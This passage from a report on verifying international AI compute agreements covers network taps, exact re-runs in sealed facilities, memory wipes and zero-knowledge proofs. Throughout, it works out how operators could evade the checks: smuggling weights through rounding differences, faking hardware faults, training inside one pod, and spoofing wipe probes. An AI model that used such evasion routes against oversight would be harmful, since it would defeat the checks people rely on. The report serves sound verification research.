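Recording every exchange is much more intrusive than asking a company how much training it did. In the system overview, Cankaya argues that states would need this detail for most of the rules they might want. These include requirements that models reason in text people can follow, that developers register their models during training, and that companies run only approved models, even internally. They also include bans on uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A company could truthfully report that all its chips were running inference while it used them for a banned campaign.

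The hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work. A system that could detect this could also detect an unapproved model or secret training, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass.

This argument is convincing for rules about how people use models but less so for limits on training. The draft treaty limits the computation in each run, and the disclosure schemes that Lifland, Dean and Larsen propose need only approximate totals for different kinds of work. A record of every customer's conversation is far more than an inspector needs for either. Cankaya also asks readers whether the requirement is "trying too much".

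Shavit gives two reasons to prefer lighter measures. Operators would accept a 1% extra cost much more readily than a 20% one, and the history of arms control suggests that the strictest checks can make states less likely to comply. Shavit would like lighter tests that establish only a few facts about a run and trigger a full re-run when something looks wrong. Telemetry or current sensors could serve as such tests, but an operator who disguised a run well enough to pass them would also avoid the re-run.

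Even a limit on total computation requires some evidence of what was computed, because a site's total doesn't show how much went into any one model. Hashes of the weights at the start and end of each declared run could show whether the run continued an earlier one, without recording what customers asked.

### Results that differ slightly

Repeating a calculation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result. A chip rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the last digits. That order can change with the number of requests in a batch. Occasionally the difference in rounding changes a word in the model's answer.

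If the facility accepted near matches, an operator could hide information in the differences. Using results from other researchers, Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, even when the verifier controls the random choices in the model's output. For a data centre with 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

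At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a model of R1's size in about a day and a half. The estimate assumes that every chip is serving users and that the operator controls all the answers. If half the chips were secretly training a model instead, sending out the finished weights would still take only three days.

The remedy is to make the re-run exact. According to Cankaya, the operator would have to record the chip type, the weights in the format used, how the software divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size for each forward pass. Only the batch size changes while a service is running. With this information, the facility can add the numbers in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights, using a program not yet designed for speed. DeepSeek has also released software for its V4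 model that gives the same result whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of performance.

Exact matches between re-run and recorded outputs would make the hidden channel much smaller, but an operator could still send signals by pretending that hardware had failed partway through an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about 1,000 bits a day at normal failure rates.

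Some mismatches would still occur without cheating, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. If the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it ignored them, cheaters could blame violations on random errors. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

### Customers' secrets

A hash protects a message only if the message is hard to guess. Language models have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if the tap hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash the entire vocabulary and look up each token of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They propose including at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

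The sealed facility is a bigger risk because computers built by a rival state would process real conversations and model weights there. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A computer might be rigged to leak one bit at a time by giving a wrong result, which would stop the release of that check. The parties would therefore have to limit how many such faults they tolerated.

Operators would also have to keep their customers' data for as long as the agreement required, or be able to regenerate it exactly. Companies that have promised business customers not to keep transcripts would have to change those contracts or serve those customers outside the scheme, which would create an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

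### Work that stays inside the building

Taps at the edge of a data centre can stop an operator from getting results out, but they don't directly prevent the computation. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of Google's TPU pods, which can contain more than 9,000 chips. If the taps recorded only traffic between pods, a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without sending anything through a tap.

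The operator would then have a secret model inside the building. The operator might carry the weights out on a drive, which is why the design also requires guards and cameras. The model could also stay in the building and work on a problem whose answer was only a few lines long. Random checks of recorded traffic can't detect such work, because there is no traffic to sample. The 96% in Cankaya and colleagues' example is the chance of catching false records and doesn't cover hidden computation.

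Verifiers could add taps inside the building or use compute accounting to look for missing chip time. They could also regularly wipe the chips' memory by filling all of it with random data, then confirm the wipe with timed questions about that data, much as in Monfared and colleagues' test of a single chip. This erases anything the operator had stored there, and the chips can then reload only approved weights. A training run would lose its progress at each wipe unless the operator had moved that progress elsewhere.

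Amodo Design's 24-hour test on one rack apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold about nine copies of the full training state of a model the size of R1. The main problem is the solid-state drives inside the servers. Cankaya expects wiping a whole pod's faster memory to take tens of minutes and wiping its drives to take hours. Keeping the drives outside the monitored racks would therefore help a great deal.

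Even then, a 30-minute wipe once a day would take up 2% of the chips' time, and an hourly one would take up half. The operator might also answer the verifier's questions from another server. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds and a neighbouring server in one or two, but Cankaya knows of no experiment in which a probe on the network detected the difference.

### What the system would cost

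Taps are cheap at the edge of the data centre and more expensive closer to the chips. Cankaya estimates the following upfront costs:

| Place | What the taps record | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside | Prompts, answers, commands, files | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models, datasets, saved weights | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical network between chips | Gradients and intermediate values | 0.2–1.5% |

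The first figure is low because text uses little bandwidth. Including the extra data that companies send with each token, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if traffic were a hundred times greater, Cankaya calculates that the equipment would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

Traffic between chips inside the building is so heavy that the taps could record only random samples of it. They would also miss traffic on the copper cables inside racks like NVIDIA's, because optical splitters don't work on copper. To capture that traffic, manufacturers would have to modify their switches or signal boosters, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year. An inference service can fit within a group of a few hundred chips, but monitoring a large training run would require either these internal taps or a boundary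 around the whole cluster.

Storing the data is affordable too. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of output from 100,000 chips would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that each token travels in its own message with 200 bytes of overhead. It covers only the drives, and there is no comparable estimate for guards, inspections or the sealed facilities.

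These are all calculations for a system that nobody has built. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. Testing whether a hostile state could defeat it would presumably take much longer.

### Cryptographic proofs instead of a sealed facility

Instead of bringing its secrets into a sealed facility, the operator could prove mathematically that a calculation was correct. In a zero-knowledge proof, it first publishes a commitment, much like a hash, to a model's weights. It then proves that the model with those weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

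Anthropic announced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026 and suggested that such proofs could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements". Developers also have their own reasons to want this technology. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions protecting deployed models against tampering and insider threats.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If this is relative to the computation for ordinary inference, proving every answer would be impractical for a commercial service. But a verifier needs proofs for only a random sample of answers, and proving one in 100,000 would add about 0.1% to the service's computation.

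Even much slower proofs might be good enough for this. In the system overview, Cankaya considers zkLLM, an older system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. If a company with 200,000 chips used 100 of them to produce such proofs, it could complete about 11,000 a day. If none failed that day, there would be 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the declared requests were false. Extrapolating from much smaller models, Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take about ten times as long.

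FlashProve protects secret models by hiding their weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system whose main proof does not hide them, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. At 11,000 proofs a day, that would take less than two days. According to *Sable*, FlashProve's proofs take up about 18.8 megabytes per request, and its developers have verified the protocol with the proof checker Lean. They have only tested the programs that run it, not proved them correct, so a bug could still let a false proof through.

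FlashProve replaces the model's usual decimal arithmetic with whole numbers. An operator would presumably have to serve this version to customers too, or the proved answer might differ from the one the customer received. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to prove answers from ordinary serving software without changing the software. One proof took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. A proof for a model with 30 billion weights took 1.5 seconds, but it covered just one part of the check and made the weights involved public.

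Proofs of training are further from practical use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Sampling helps much less with training runs than with chatbot services, because a run has far fewer steps than a service has requests. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving 299 steps would take as much as running 299,000, which is more than many whole runs contain. Re-running those 299 steps in a sealed facility would take only about as much computation as running them the first time, though the facility would need enough memory to hold the model.

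Xia and colleagues also describe a method for proving that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The work required doesn't grow with the length of the training run. This method might suit a rule about a model's abilities, but it wouldn't reveal how much computation went into the model.

### What simulations would need

Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network or simulating the climate, and proposed exempting some chips from logging until researchers found one. The system's guarantee would then cover only the chips an operator had agreed to have monitored. To distinguish AI training from other work, Shavit suggested that the tools that prepare non-AI programs could sign them, or that every chip could save snapshots of its code and memory for inspectors to sort later.

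Network taps can hash a simulation's data as easily as a chatbot's. The sealed facility could then repeat part of the run from a saved state, provided it reproduced the original rounding. Cankaya's facility could in principle run any program, but the list of details to record covers only neural networks, so engineers would need to write a similar list for each major simulation program. The taps would have to surround every chip in the job, since those chips exchange data at each time step. Engineers would also need to redesign the cryptographic proofs, because systems like FlashProve are built for neural networks, not 64-bit physics calculations.

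A successful re-run would show only that the declared program produced the declared results. Inspectors would still have to read the program to check that it wasn't also training a neural network, and a state would be very unlikely to let them read its weapons codes.
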